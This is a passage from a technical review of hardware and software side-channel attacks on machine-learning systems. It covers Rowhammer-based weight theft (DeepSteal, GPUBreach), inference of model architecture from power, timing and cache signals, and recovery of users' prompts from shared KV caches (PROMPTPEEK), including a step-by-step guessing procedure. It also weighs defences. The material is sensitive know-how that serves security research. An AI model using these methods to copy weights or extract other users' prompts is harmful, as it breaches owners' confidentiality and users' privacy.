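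The attacker reads only its own memory, so process isolation does not prevent the attack. The attack is a side channel under the definitions used here, although it reveals actual stored bits. The attacker can use each vulnerable cell to learn only one bit at a time, so it also has to make the operating system repeatedly move the victim's data to new locations.

Rakin and colleagues ran the attack on a desktop computer with an Intel Haswell processor and 8 GB of DDR3, an old type of memory. In this memory, 71% of the pages (blocks of memory) had at least one vulnerable cell. The target was an image classifier that ran on the CPU and stored each weight in 8 bits. The attacker shared the computer and had no special privileges, but already knew the network's architecture and had about 8% of its training images.

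The main target, ResNet-18, has 11 million weights. After 4,000 rounds, the attacker had about 90% of the leading bits. This took 10.4 days when the attacker focused on leading bits and 17.3 days when it collected all bits. The 17.3-day attack recovered 55–63% of the weights completely.

The leading bit is the most useful because it shows whether the weight is negative. An 8-bit weight lies between −128 and 127. If its leading bit is 0, the range shrinks to 0–127, and if the next bit is 1, it shrinks to 64–127. Knowing only the last bit would reveal whether the number is odd or even, which is nearly worthless. The researchers used these ranges to train a substitute model. They kept the fully recovered weights fixed and chose the others to minimize

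*L* + *λ* × Σ ‖*Wₗ* − *Mₗ*‖

Here *L* measures the substitute's errors on the training images, *Wₗ* contains its weights in layer *l*, and *Mₗ* contains the midpoints of their possible ranges. *λ* sets how strongly training pulls the weights towards those midpoints. For weights the attacker knew nothing about, the researchers left out the second term.

The table shows the accuracy of the substitutes. Those in the second column had the right architecture and the same few training images, but no leaked bits.

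| Network and task | No leaked bits | With leaked bits | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 kinds of object | 72.7% | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| VGG-11, 10 kinds of object | 70.9% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| ResNeXt-50, 100 kinds of object | 32.8% | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

For ResNet-18 on the first task, the leading bits alone gave 88.7%, and an extra week of collecting the other bits added half a percentage point. For VGG-11, the other bits added almost 5 points. On traffic signs, the leaked bits made little difference, because anyone with a few thousand images could train a nearly equivalent model without them.

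DeepSteal also compares its method with MixMatch, which trains on a small number of labelled images and uses no leaked weights. On a different network, MixMatch reached 93.2% accuracy and DeepSteal reached 90.4%. An attacker who wants only an accurate classifier may therefore have an easier option than running Rowhammer for ten days.

The leaked bits made a larger difference to an attacker who wanted to fool this particular model. The researchers used the ResNet-18 substitute to design adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err. The original model correctly classified only 1.9% of the examples designed with the leaked bits, compared with 62.6% of those designed without them.

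At this experiment's rate, collecting the leading bits of 7 billion weights would take about 18 years. The method also read weights from the CPU's main memory, but large language models usually run from GPU memory.

### Corrupting a GPU's page tables

*GPUBreach* uses Rowhammer on the GPU's own memory to bypass isolation altogether. A page table maps each address a program uses to a physical location. NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as ordinary data, so a Rowhammer bit flip can change them.

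The attacker gets one of its own page tables placed next to memory it can hammer. Hammering then flips a bit in a table entry, which makes the entry point to a different location. The attacker repeats this until the entry points to memory the attacker controls, then gets the driver to place another of its page tables there. The attacker can now rewrite its own address mappings, which the hardware follows as usual, and so can read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

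The attacker is again a co-tenant who only needs to run ordinary GPU programs. The researchers demonstrated the attack on an RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card, with memory error correction switched off. Finding each usable weak spot took about three hours of testing. Of the 34 bit flips they found, 9 were suitable. After this preparation, taking control of the GPU's memory took 17 seconds on average.

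They then copied the weights of language models running on the same card. A complete copy of about 16 GB took a minute and a half. The researchers used these copies to find out which family of models each one belonged to. For every layer, they calculated the average weight, the spread of the weights and the share that were zero, which gave them a fingerprint. They compared fingerprints using a weighted form of cosine similarity, which in its basic form is

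cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*²)

The result is 1 if two lists of numbers have the same pattern, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The test covered 11 models from four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma), including fine-tuned versions. *GPUBreach* states that the similarity within each family was above 0.99, although its table gives 0.97 for one version of Gemma. The Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2, but the correct family had the highest score every time.

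The researchers left rebuilding a working model from the copied weights to future work. An attacker would still have to sort the bytes into the right matrices, as Zhu and colleagues did for much smaller models. This would probably be easier than the attack itself, at least for a model with a public architecture, because the researchers had already worked out where the layers of known models begin.

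A co-tenant might be able to copy the weight file from disk instead of reading the weights from memory. In a further step, the researchers used the compromised GPU to alter data that NVIDIA's driver on the host accepts without checking, and gained full administrator rights on the machine, which are enough to read the file. The attack worked even with the IOMMU enabled, a hardware feature that restricts which parts of host memory a device can reach. It assumed that the attacker had learned certain operating system addresses by other means.

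The evidence for the complete attack comes from one card, which the paper's reviewers raised as a concern. The researchers also tried the final step on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but had to simulate the bit flips because they had observed none on either. A heise news article, also titled *GPUBreach*, names two related attacks on GPU memory, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GeForge also gives an attacker administrator rights, but only if the IOMMU is switched off.

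### Error-correcting memory and NVIDIA's advice

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. When a program reads the data, the hardware typically uses the check bits to repair a single flipped bit or to detect two. A Rowhammer attack that depends on one flip fails when the hardware repairs it.

On cards like the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB out of 48, and slows programs down by up to 10%. *GPUBreach* identifies two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, so its assumption that ECC is off is realistic for this class of hardware. Most data-centre cards use a different type of memory, HBM, and the researchers knew of no successful Rowhammer attack on it.

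In July 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC after University of Toronto researchers published GPUHammer, an attack that ruins a model's accuracy by flipping bits in its weights (The Hacker News, 2025). The same university's *GPUBreach* team reported their attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its notice.

In August 2026, NVIDIA published updated guidance on a new attack, GPUThor. According to OSG (2026), a consortium for research computing, GPUThor flips several bits at once, which overwhelms the ECC that had stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that GPUThor hammers memory in an uneven pattern, as an earlier attack on CPUs did, and warns that ECC may no longer be enough. The *GPUBreach* paper had raised this possibility because attacks on CPU memory had already defeated ECC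 by causing three or more bit flips.

Operators should still switch ECC on, because it blocks GPUBreach as published and makes similar attacks harder, but it is no longer enough to justify sharing a vulnerable card with strangers. A more lasting solution has to come from the vendor. The driver could keep page tables well away from ordinary data, or the GPU could store a cryptographic check with each page-table entry and refuse any entry that fails it. *GPUBreach* predicts that the cryptographic check would stop the attack completely.

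### The argument from model size

One might conclude from the attacks on power use and electromagnetic signals that a large model is protected by nothing more than its size. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Recovering a single weight takes minutes.
2. Every way of getting at the weights is similarly slow.
3. The attacker needs all the weights.
4. The attacker needs their exact values.

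If all four were true, stealing a model with billions of weights would take thousands of years.

The claim that recovering a single weight takes minutes is fair for attacks on physical signals. Rakin, who co-led the DeepSteal work, wrote on Computer Architecture Today in April 2026 that no existing side channel can recover the weights of models with billions of them in a scalable and predictable way. He thinks complete recovery may be too ambitious even for a smaller image model. His judgement is credible because he has spent years attempting such recovery, but it covers only side channels.

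### Direct reads are fast

The published rates show that not every attack is slow. The table applies these rates to the example model with 7 billion weights. All three times are extrapolations, the first two from much smaller models.

| Method | Position of the attacker | What the attacker gets | Time for 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic signals, at 5 minutes per weight | Physical access | Exact weights | About 66,600 years |
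| DeepSteal | Co-tenant | About 90% of the leading bits | About 18 years |
| GPUBreach | Co-tenant | Exact weights | About 80 seconds |

The Hermes attack does not fit into the table because its duration depended mainly on the number of packets. It took up to 10 minutes on a classifier with 274,442 weights and up to 17 minutes on one with 55 times as many.

Making a model larger helps protect its weights from attackers who have to infer them indirectly, but does little against an attacker who can read the GPU's memory. At GPUBreach's rate, copying a model a hundred times the size of the example would take a little over two hours, if the attacker could reach all the GPUs that held it. ECC or the absence of co-tenants protects the weights from this kind of attack.

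### Fine-tuned models have fewer secret weights

The attacker does not need all the weights if most of them are public. Horvath and colleagues make this objection in *Kraken*. Many companies take an open model and adapt it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapted version is

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

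*B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. Their shared dimension is the rank. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, *B* has 4,096 × 16 values and *A* has 16 × 4,096. Suppose the company adapts two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers:

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 values for each adapted matrix

131,072 × 2 × 32 = 8,388,608 values in total

The attacker can download everything else. That leaves about 8.4 million secret values, over 800 times fewer than 7 billion. At 5 minutes each, recovering them would still take about 80 years on one computer, or about a month if the attacker divided the work among 1,000 computers.

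That estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because the adapters are spread over all 32 layers, and in simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, recovery became much harder deeper in the network. With a language model, the attacker also can't choose convenient inputs. So the objection is right that the attacker has much less work to do, but the theft is still not practical with the methods published so far.

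A company may also merge the adapter into the model, so that the GPU stores only *W′*. This changes over a billion weights, but the attacker doesn't need to read them all. The difference between *W′* and the public *W* still has rank 16, so 16 of its rows and 16 of its columns are normally enough to calculate the rest. However, the server rounds *W′* before storing it, and the rounding errors could spoil the calculation if the adapter made only small changes.

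Fine-tuning matters much more for attacks that read memory. At 2 bytes per value, the unmerged adapters take up less than 17 MB, so 256 non-overlapping leaks of 64 KB could cover them, while the whole model would need about 214,000. The adapters also have fewer values than the ResNet-18 that DeepSteal attacked. If the adapters were stored as 8-bit numbers in equally vulnerable main memory, collecting most of their leading bits would take about eight days. None of these studies tested this kind of attack on an adapter.

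None of this helps an attacker targeting a model that a company trained from scratch. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker has to recover all the weights.

### An imitation may not need exact weights

An attacker may be satisfied with different weights that produce the same results. Rakin describes the original model as a function *f* and the stolen one as *g*, and calls them functionally equivalent if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x* that the attacker cares about. Someone copying a translation service, for example, only needs the two models to match on translation.

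DeepSteal is the best evidence for Rakin's view that coarse information about a model's weights can help an attacker train an imitation of it. With only the leading bits of the weights, which mainly give their signs, the ResNet-18 substitute came within 5 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Qaiss and colleagues also built an equally accurate copy of a small classifier without recovering every weight exactly.

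These results fall short of strict equivalence. Rakin and colleagues also measured fidelity, the share of test images to which both models give the same label, whether or not it is correct. On the task with 10 kinds of object, the ResNet-18 substitute trained with all the leaked bits had a fidelity of 90.6%. That was enough for designing adversarial examples, but would not be enough for someone who needed to predict the original's answer in every case.

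It is also unclear whether the approach would work for a large language model. The DeepSteal attacker had thousands of training images and a task with at most 100 possible answers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and its developer may keep the training data secret. Rakin acknowledges that an attacker may not have any of the training data, even when sharing a machine with the victim. He also considers recovered weights useless until the attacker knows the model's architecture.

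## Inferring architecture and training hyperparameters

BarraCUDA and DeepSteal, two of the attacks on weights, assumed that the attacker already knew the model's architecture. If the model is private, the attacker first has to find out its architecture hyperparameters, often through side channels.

Papers on these attacks often say "hyperparameters" without specifying which kind. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas) uses the word as a synonym for the architecture. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues) uses it for the settings of each layer, such as the number and size of its filters. Neither meaning includes the learning rate, batch size or optimizer. A claim that an attack "steals hyperparameters" therefore usually refers to the architecture, including layer settings, and there is much less evidence on training hyperparameters.

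### Why a model's shape leaks

Most of a model's work consists of matrix multiplications, and the sizes of the matrices largely determine how long each one takes. Suppose a layer multiplies an *m* × *k* matrix of inputs by a *k* × *n* matrix of weights. In a language model, *m* is the number of tokens processed together, *k* is the width of the layer's input and *n* is the width of its output. The result has *m* × *n* entries, and each one is a sum of *k* products, so the number of multiplications is

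*m* × *k* × *n*

The chip also has to read both matrices and write the result, so the amount of numbers it moves is at least

*m* × *k* + *k* × *n* + *m* × *n*

An attacker who sends the prompt knows *m*. Suppose *m* is 100 and the attacker's measurements suggest 6,000,000 multiplications and 110,000 numbers moved. Dividing 6,000,000 by 100 gives *k* × *n* = 60,000. Subtracting that from 110,000 leaves 50,000, which equals 100 × (*k* + *n*), so *k* + *n* = 500. Only 200 and 300 have a product of 60,000 and a sum of 500. The attacker can't tell from this layer alone which is the input width, but the input width has to match the previous layer's output width.

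Real measurements also include delays unrelated to the layer, and GPU kernels work on tiles of a fixed size, so two slightly different widths can take the same time. Many attackers therefore run known models on similar hardware, record the signal from each and train a classifier to match the victim's signal to one of them. This handles noise better than solving equations does, but the classifier can only choose among the answers it was trained on.

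### Early attacks

*Cache Telepathy* (2018) targeted models running on CPUs. A fast matrix library cuts large matrices into blocks and repeats the same routines for each block. A co-tenant that shares the processor's cache can count these repetitions and estimate the sizes of the matrices. According to *Cache Telepathy*, this reduced the possible architectures for a VGG image classifier from more than 10³⁵ to 16. Park and colleagues point out that the attack works only if the victim uses a known multiplication routine. The attack is also less effective on newer Intel server processors because of how their caches are organized.

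DeepSniffer, from 2020, applied the idea to NVIDIA GPUs. It learned how the volume of memory reads and writes relates to the type of layer, and which layers tend to follow one another. TPUXtract used electromagnetic signals from Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices. It reconstructed the network one layer at a time by comparing the recorded signal with the signals of candidate layers, so the victim's model did not have to be on a list of known models.

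### Identifying transformers from power and temperature readings

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used a GPU's power and temperature readings, with no probe or shared cache. The readings came from nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool, which users can run without administrator rights. The researchers took about seven readings per second, which is far too slow to see individual multiplications, but a larger model draws more power and heats the card faster.

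They targeted transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In a first test on a laptop GPU, power rose by a few watts while a small translation model read a sentence, then climbed in steps as it wrote the translation. Models with more layers produced more steps. An ordinary image classifier drew a steady 27.5 watts.

The main experiments used an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre card. The researchers recorded each model 100 times, for 120 seconds each time, while it ran continuously, and trained classifiers on 80% of the recordings.

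| What the classifier had to identify | Possible answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Family of a public language model | 4 | 89% |
| Family of a public image model | 4 | 84.75% |
| Attention heads of a T5 language model | 4 | 100% |
| Layers of a Meta language model | 2 | 100% |
| Attention heads of the researchers' own models | 4 | 100% |
| Layers of their own models with 16 heads | 4 | 96.25% |

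*Energon* reports an average of over 89% for identifying the model family, but that figure applies only to language models. The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, since the classifier for Meta's models chose between only two. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that an attacker can realistically work from a list of known models because the most popular public models share a small set of shapes. That is reasonable when the target company runs an open model, but an attacker facing a new private design would get the closest match on the list, which could be wrong.

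Accuracy barely fell when other programs ran on the card. With a large matrix multiplication running in parallel, the classifier still identified the family 89.25% of the time. According to the paper, the attack also works across MIG instances because the power and temperature sensors serve the whole card. The experiments do not demonstrate this, because the A40 does not support MIG.

The researchers then built image models with the leaked number of layers and heads, and used them to design adversarial examples. These fooled the original models about 93% of the time on average. The researchers did not test examples designed without the leaked information for comparison, so it is unclear how much the leak helped.

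An attacker with better equipment can infer a model's architecture without running anything on the victim's machine. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes ModelSpy, which reconstructs a model's complete architecture from the GPU's electromagnetic signals, picked up from several metres away, even through walls.

### Timing the victim's turns on the GPU

Programs that share an NVIDIA GPU normally take turns running on it. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues found that a turn lasts at most about 2.1 milliseconds on three generations of NVIDIA cards, and that a program with less to do gives up its turn early. They used this to measure how long the victim program's turns last.

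The attacker launches a kernel that does nothing except count for 2.5 ms. This is slightly too long for one turn, so the GPU interrupts it after about 2.1 ms, runs the victim, and then lets the attacker finish the remaining 0.4 ms. Switching adds about 0.2 ms. If the kernel takes 3.2 ms from start to finish, the victim's turn lasted

3.2 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 0.5 ms

The attacker repeats this thousands of times and gets a sequence of turn durations. Layers of different sizes keep the GPU busy for different lengths of time, so each model produces its own pattern.

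Kim and colleagues tested the attack on 20 image classification models while the victim was training them. The attacker's classifier, which had learned the patterns of all 20 models, identified the right one with an average F1 score of 94.4%. (The F1 score combines the share of the attacker's answers that were correct with the share of each model's runs that the attacker recognized.) Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The attack worked almost as well when the victim trained on images the attacker had never used.

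Unlike *Energon*, this attack performed much worse when background activity changed. The average score was 85.9% when the same number of other programs ran during preparation and attack, but fell to 67.7% when the number differed, and to 50.2% in the worst case. An attacker could reduce the problem by checking how busy the GPU is and preparing for several levels of activity.

The victim was training a model, but the attack revealed only the model's architecture. The researchers varied the training images but do not report varying the batch size. A different batch size would probably change the length of the turns, which might confuse the attacker but might also reveal the batch size to an attacker who had prepared for it.

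### Recovering layer sizes from an SGX enclave

Park and colleagues' attack is more demanding but can reveal details of a model the attacker has never seen. The victim runs its model on a CPU inside an enclave, the region of memory that SGX shields from the machine's operator. The operator can still interrupt the enclave, and can measure how long each instruction takes by setting a timer to go off after almost every one.

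The time of one instruction reveals little, but a long sequence of times reveals which function of the machine-learning library is running. The attack then works in two stages:

1. The order of the functions shows the type of each layer, because each type calls its own functions.
2. The number of times a loop repeats inside a function shows the size of the layer. For example, the loop that adds a constant to each filter's output repeats once per filter.

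The attacker can calculate some of the other settings. In a layer that slides a filter across an image, the sizes have to satisfy

stride = (input height + 2 × padding − filter size) / (output height − 1)

The stride is how far the filter moves at each step, and the padding is a blank border around the image. If the input and output are both 32 pixels high and the filter is 3 pixels high, a stride of 1 requires a padding of 1. A stride of 2 would require a padding of 16.5, which is impossible.

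The researchers trained the attack on 300 randomly generated networks and tested it on 100 others for each of three libraries. It always found the right number of layers. On average, it recovered 97.3% of a model's layer types and architecture hyperparameters with Darknet, 96.4% with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% with ONNX Runtime. It did worst on layers that shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. With TensorFlow Lite, it found the size of that window 58% of the time.

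This experiment also shows more clearly how a leaked architecture helps an attacker. Adversarial examples designed with the reconstructed architecture fooled a small classifier called LeNet 57.8% of the time, compared with 34.0% for examples designed with the best of the other architectures tested. For VGG-7, the figures were 83.4% and 46.3%.

The attacker has to operate the machine, know which library and version the victim uses, and have a copy of the program to study. The researchers also reserved a processor core for the victim, assumed the attacker knew the size of the input images, and averaged 50 recordings per model. A dishonest cloud provider could meet these conditions without much difficulty. The tests covered only image networks on a CPU, so they are weak evidence about large language models on GPUs.

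### Training hyperparameters

A server that only answers requests does not use training hyperparameters, so an attacker has to observe training to infer them. Even then, some hyperparameters change only the values the hardware processes, without changing how much work it does.

In the simplest form of training, each weight *w* changes at every step according to

*w* ← *w* − *η* × *g*

Here *η* is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient, which measures how the error changes with the weight. Multiplying by 0.001 takes as long as multiplying by 0.0001, so an attacker who only measures time learns nothing about the learning rate. Correlation analysis of power or electromagnetic signals might reveal it in principle, but the attacker would have to know the gradients.

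| Training hyperparameter | What it changes on the hardware | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | The value of one number | None in timing or memory use |
| Schedule (how the learning rate changes over time) | The value of that number at each step | None in timing or memory use |
| Batch size (examples per step) | The number of rows *m* in the matrix multiplications | Longer operations that use more memory |
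| Optimizer (the rule for updating weights) | How many extra numbers the program stores for each weight | Longer updates with more memory traffic |
| Number of epochs (passes through the training data) | How often the whole process repeats | A repeating pattern |

The entries in the table follow from how training works, and published experiments support only some of them. The clearest direct evidence concerns epochs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight connected GPUs. A program on one GPU can store data in another GPU's memory, and that data passes through the second GPU's cache. The attacker fills part of that cache with its own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read the data again. A slow read means the victim's program has pushed the attacker's data out of the cache.

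The victim trained a small network with a single hidden layer to recognize handwritten digits. With 64 neurons in that layer, the attacker counted an average of 5,653 slow reads for each monitored part of the cache. The average rose to 6,846 with 128 neurons, 8,744 with 256 and 10,197 with 512, so the four sizes were easy to tell apart. Layer size is again an architecture hyperparameter, but the attack also revealed a training hyperparameter, the number of epochs. When the victim trained for two epochs, the same activity appeared twice in a plot of the slow reads, and the researchers could count the epochs by eye. They call the attack preliminary, and they tested it on an otherwise quiet machine. The number of epochs is also one of the least valuable training settings to steal.

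In *Leaky DNN*, published by Wei and colleagues in 2020, the attacker shared a GPU with a victim who was training a model, and collected measurements as the GPU switched between them. Kim and colleagues write that the attack inferred "hyperparameters" from the training of three networks. Mohammadi and colleagues specify the types and order of the layers. Neither account mentions a learning rate, batch size or optimizer. Both are consistent with an attack that recovered only the architecture, so they are not evidence that it recovered any training hyperparameter.

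Chaudhuri and colleagues make a stronger claim about the attack in *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack* (Xiang et al., 2020). They say it reveals "training hyperparameters", but do not specify which ones. They list it among attacks on models running on CPUs and small devices. Small devices usually run models trained elsewhere, so this may be another loose use of "hyperparameters".

Physical signals can show that training is taking place. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. They recorded 17 open-weight language models during training and inference, along with 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier given five seconds of the signal could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training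 data.

The optimizer's update was the clearest sign of training. A training step runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates the gradients, and then updates the weights. During the update, which inference doesn't include, the processor does little arithmetic and mostly waits for data from memory, so the power draw briefly drops.

Gargiulo and Kulp think this leak could help governments check that data centres comply with an agreement to limit the training of large models. An operator can falsify readings from the GPU's own sensors more easily than those from an inspector's probe. The researchers tried to disguise training in four ways, such as mixing it with inference, and tested the detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of training runs under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% of the runs that mixed small LoRA updates with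 inference. An extra rule based on the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. All the measurements came from a single GPU, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on other hardware or on a large cluster.

The classifier does not estimate any training setting, but the signal may contain one. The time between two updates is the length of a training step. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 42 billion operations per token. If the GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second and the updates come two seconds apart, each step processes about

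800 trillion / 42 billion ≈ 19,000 tokens

To estimate the batch size in tokens, an observer would have to know the model's size and how efficiently the GPU runs. Gargiulo and Kulp did not attempt such an estimate.

None of these experiments recovered a learning rate, a schedule or a batch size, but there may be easier ways to obtain them. A training program keeps its settings as ordinary numbers in the host's memory, where a buffer over-read or an intruder with administrator rights could expose them. Programmers also often pass the learning rate and batch size on the command line, and on many Linux machines any user can list the commands that other users are running. Saved copies of a half-trained model usually include the optimizer's settings so that training can resume. These routes are plausible but not demonstrated attacks, and a developer who wants to keep a training recipe secret should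 probably address them before side channels.

### Defences and what they cost

Developers use a GPU's performance counters to find out why a program is slow. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues used them to infer the number of neurons in another user's network. NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users. Wei and colleagues got around this by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine. The restriction therefore works only if customers cannot choose the driver. It also makes it harder for honest customers to speed up their programs.

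Restricting counters does not stop the newer attacks, because *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* uses an ordinary timing function and *Energon* uses power and temperature readings. On Intel CPUs, *DeepTheft* (2023) inferred architectures from power readings. According to Park and colleagues, recent processor updates blur those readings when SGX is in use. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should disable such readings for sensitive uses, including MIG and confidential computing. Customers could then not see whether their GPU is overheating, so the researchers suggest that the system warn them instead. Losing direct access to the readings seems a minor drawback on a shared card.

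Noise is less reliable. A steady background load hardly affected *Energon*, and an attacker who knows about the load can include it when training the classifier. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that unpredictable noise works better, but it uses GPU time that could be sold to customers. As a rough guide to the overhead, Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, and the improved detector still caught most of them. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose keeping several smaller versions of a model and choosing one at random for each request. They did not test this, and the versions would have to differ enough to confuse an attacker while remaining similar enough to satisfy users.

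Constant-time execution removes the differences that an attacker measures. *Telekine*, a system for using cloud GPUs securely, makes the activity that the cloud provider can observe independent of secret data. The *Telekine* paper shows why this is necessary by identifying what was in a picture from the timing of GPU kernels alone. But a fixed schedule can still reveal a model's shape if it fits only that model. To hide the shape, the operator would have to make different models look alike, for instance by padding their matrices with zeros to a common size. Padding a square weight matrix from width 4,096 to 5,120 increases its multiplications per token by 56%, since (5,120 / 4,096)² ≈ 1.56. Hiding the number of layers would require adding layers that do nothing useful.

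Kim and colleagues recommend defending against *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* by giving every program turns of equal length. This would waste GPU time whenever a program finished early, but they do not measure how much. They also recommend MIG, because each instance has its own schedule. MIG does not stop every timing attack, though. Nazaraliyev and colleagues could tell language models apart across MIG instances on a GH200. Renting out whole GPUs is not enough to prevent attacks on a machine like the DGX-1 either, because the attacker in *Spy in the GPU-box* was already using a different GPU from the victim.

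## Recovering users' prompts and answers from caches

Caches can expose the text of prompts and answers as well as a model's shape. The serving software's KV cache and the processor's hardware caches both save time by reusing earlier work, so an attacker can learn what someone else did by checking which requests or memory reads are fast.

### How a shared KV cache confirms a guess

The keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same words, their cache entries are identical up to the first difference, so the server can compute them for one user and reuse them for another. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models, can do this automatically (Wu, Zhang et al., *I Know What You Asked*, 2025).

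Reuse makes the second answer start sooner. A customer who sends "Draft a letter to my landlord" and gets the first token unusually quickly can conclude that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker would almost never guess a whole prompt at once, but can build it up one token at a time:

1. Start with a beginning that is already known or easy to guess.
2. Use a language model on another computer to list likely next tokens.
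3. Send the beginning to the server with each candidate token attached.
4. Keep the candidate that reuses cached entries, and return to step 2.

If each of ten unknown tokens has 100 plausible values, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but this procedure needs at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 guesses.

A single cached token saves so little time that the difference is hard to detect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, tested a 300-token text on Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta. The first token arrived 17.68 ms sooner when the text was in the cache. That is an average saving of about 0.06 ms per cached token, far less than the usual variation in network delays. The attacker can't average out this variation by repeating a guess, because the first attempt caches the guessed text and makes every later attempt fast, even if the guess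 was wrong.

### Using the order of the answers

PROMPTPEEK, the attack by Wu and colleagues, avoids this problem by using the order in which the server answers requests. By default, SGLang moves a waiting request ahead of others if more of its beginning is in the cache, and one extra matching token is enough to move it ahead.

Suppose the attacker has recovered "Draft a letter to my" and wants to test whether the next token is "boss", "landlord" or "doctor". The attacker picks a very unlikely token, such as "%", and sends many identical dummy requests that read "Draft a letter to my %", then one request for each candidate, then more dummies.

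The first few dummies occupy the GPU, and the server stores their cache entries. All the dummies still waiting therefore match six tokens. "Landlord" also matches six because of the victim's prompt, while "boss" and "doctor" match only five. The server handles requests with equal matches in order of arrival, so the answer for "landlord" comes back between the two groups of dummies, and the wrong guesses come back after both groups. The delay between the right guess and the wrong ones is the time the server takes to process a whole batch, which is much easier to detect than 0.06 ms.

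The attacker is an ordinary remote client who knows how the server schedules requests and how the model splits text into tokens. The researchers tested the attack on Llama 2 13B running on one 80 GB NVIDIA A100. The table shows the results when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt in advance.

| Source of the prompts | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Not recovered | Average share of text recovered | Candidates per token |
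|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates from a prompt marketplace | 56 | 102 | 22 | 64% | 212 |
| Role-playing instructions | 120 | 33 | 0 | 87% | 126 |
| Simple tasks | 899 | 101 | 0 | 93% | 172 |

Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but this includes partly recovered prompts. They recovered 81% of the prompts completely (1,075 of 1,333). The marketplace templates were harder to recover because they contained typos, emojis and unusual formatting, which the attacker's language model predicted badly. A single rare token can stop the attack because the attacker must recover each token before moving on to the next.

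Recovering a prompt is much easier when the attacker already knows its template, perhaps because the attacker and the user have the same app. With the template known, the researchers recovered all of the user's own entries for 1,318 of the 1,333 prompts. In a fitness template, 60 candidates were enough to reveal a person's gender, age, weight and height.

That count excludes the dummy requests. In these tests, the researchers sent one candidate at a time to a server that could process 16 requests at once. The attack needs more than 16 dummies on each side of the candidate, so each candidate took at least 35 requests, and recovering the four facts took at least 60 × 35 = 2,100. Wu and colleagues modelled ordinary users on a ChatGPT limit of 40 messages every three hours. An attacker with the same limit would need more than six days. Paid programming interfaces usually allow many more requests,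 but a provider could probably spot thousands of nearly identical requests that each ask for a single token.

The researchers measured how much text they recovered and how many requests they sent. Neither measure shows the attack's false-positive rate, meaning how often it accepted a wrong token.

### Obstacles in a real service

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, argue that modern memory management makes such guessing infeasible. Systems that use PagedAttention, as vLLM does, store the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuse a block only if all 16 match. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible blocks.

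This overstates the protection because it treats every token as unknown and equally likely. In a known template, a block may contain only one or two unknown tokens. If the only unknown is a yes-or-no answer, the attacker needs at most two guesses. Blocks do make longer secrets much safer. Suppose a prompt contains a random 12-digit account number, which the tokenizer splits into four groups of three digits. Testing one group at a time takes an average of about 500 guesses per group, or 2,000 in all. If all four groups fall into the same block, the attacker has to guess them together, which takes an average of about 500 billion guesses.

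If the prompt begins with a private instruction or an earlier conversation, the attacker also has to recover that part first. When Sun and colleagues used the right 300-token document but the wrong beginning, the time difference fell from 17.68 ms to 0.06 ms, too small to distinguish from noise. Some newer software can reuse passages from the middle of a prompt, which brings the leak back. The next section covers this for retrieved documents.

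Other users' traffic limits how long the attacker has, because new prompts eventually push the target prompt out of memory. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the length of the recovered text dropped once there were more than 200 simulated users, together sending about 0.8 requests per second. A busy commercial server probably receives more than that. But many newer models have smaller cache entries, so prompts stay in memory longer. With Llama 3 8B, the researchers recovered all 153 role-playing prompts completely. Moving old entries to the host's memory or disk would also give an attacker more time.

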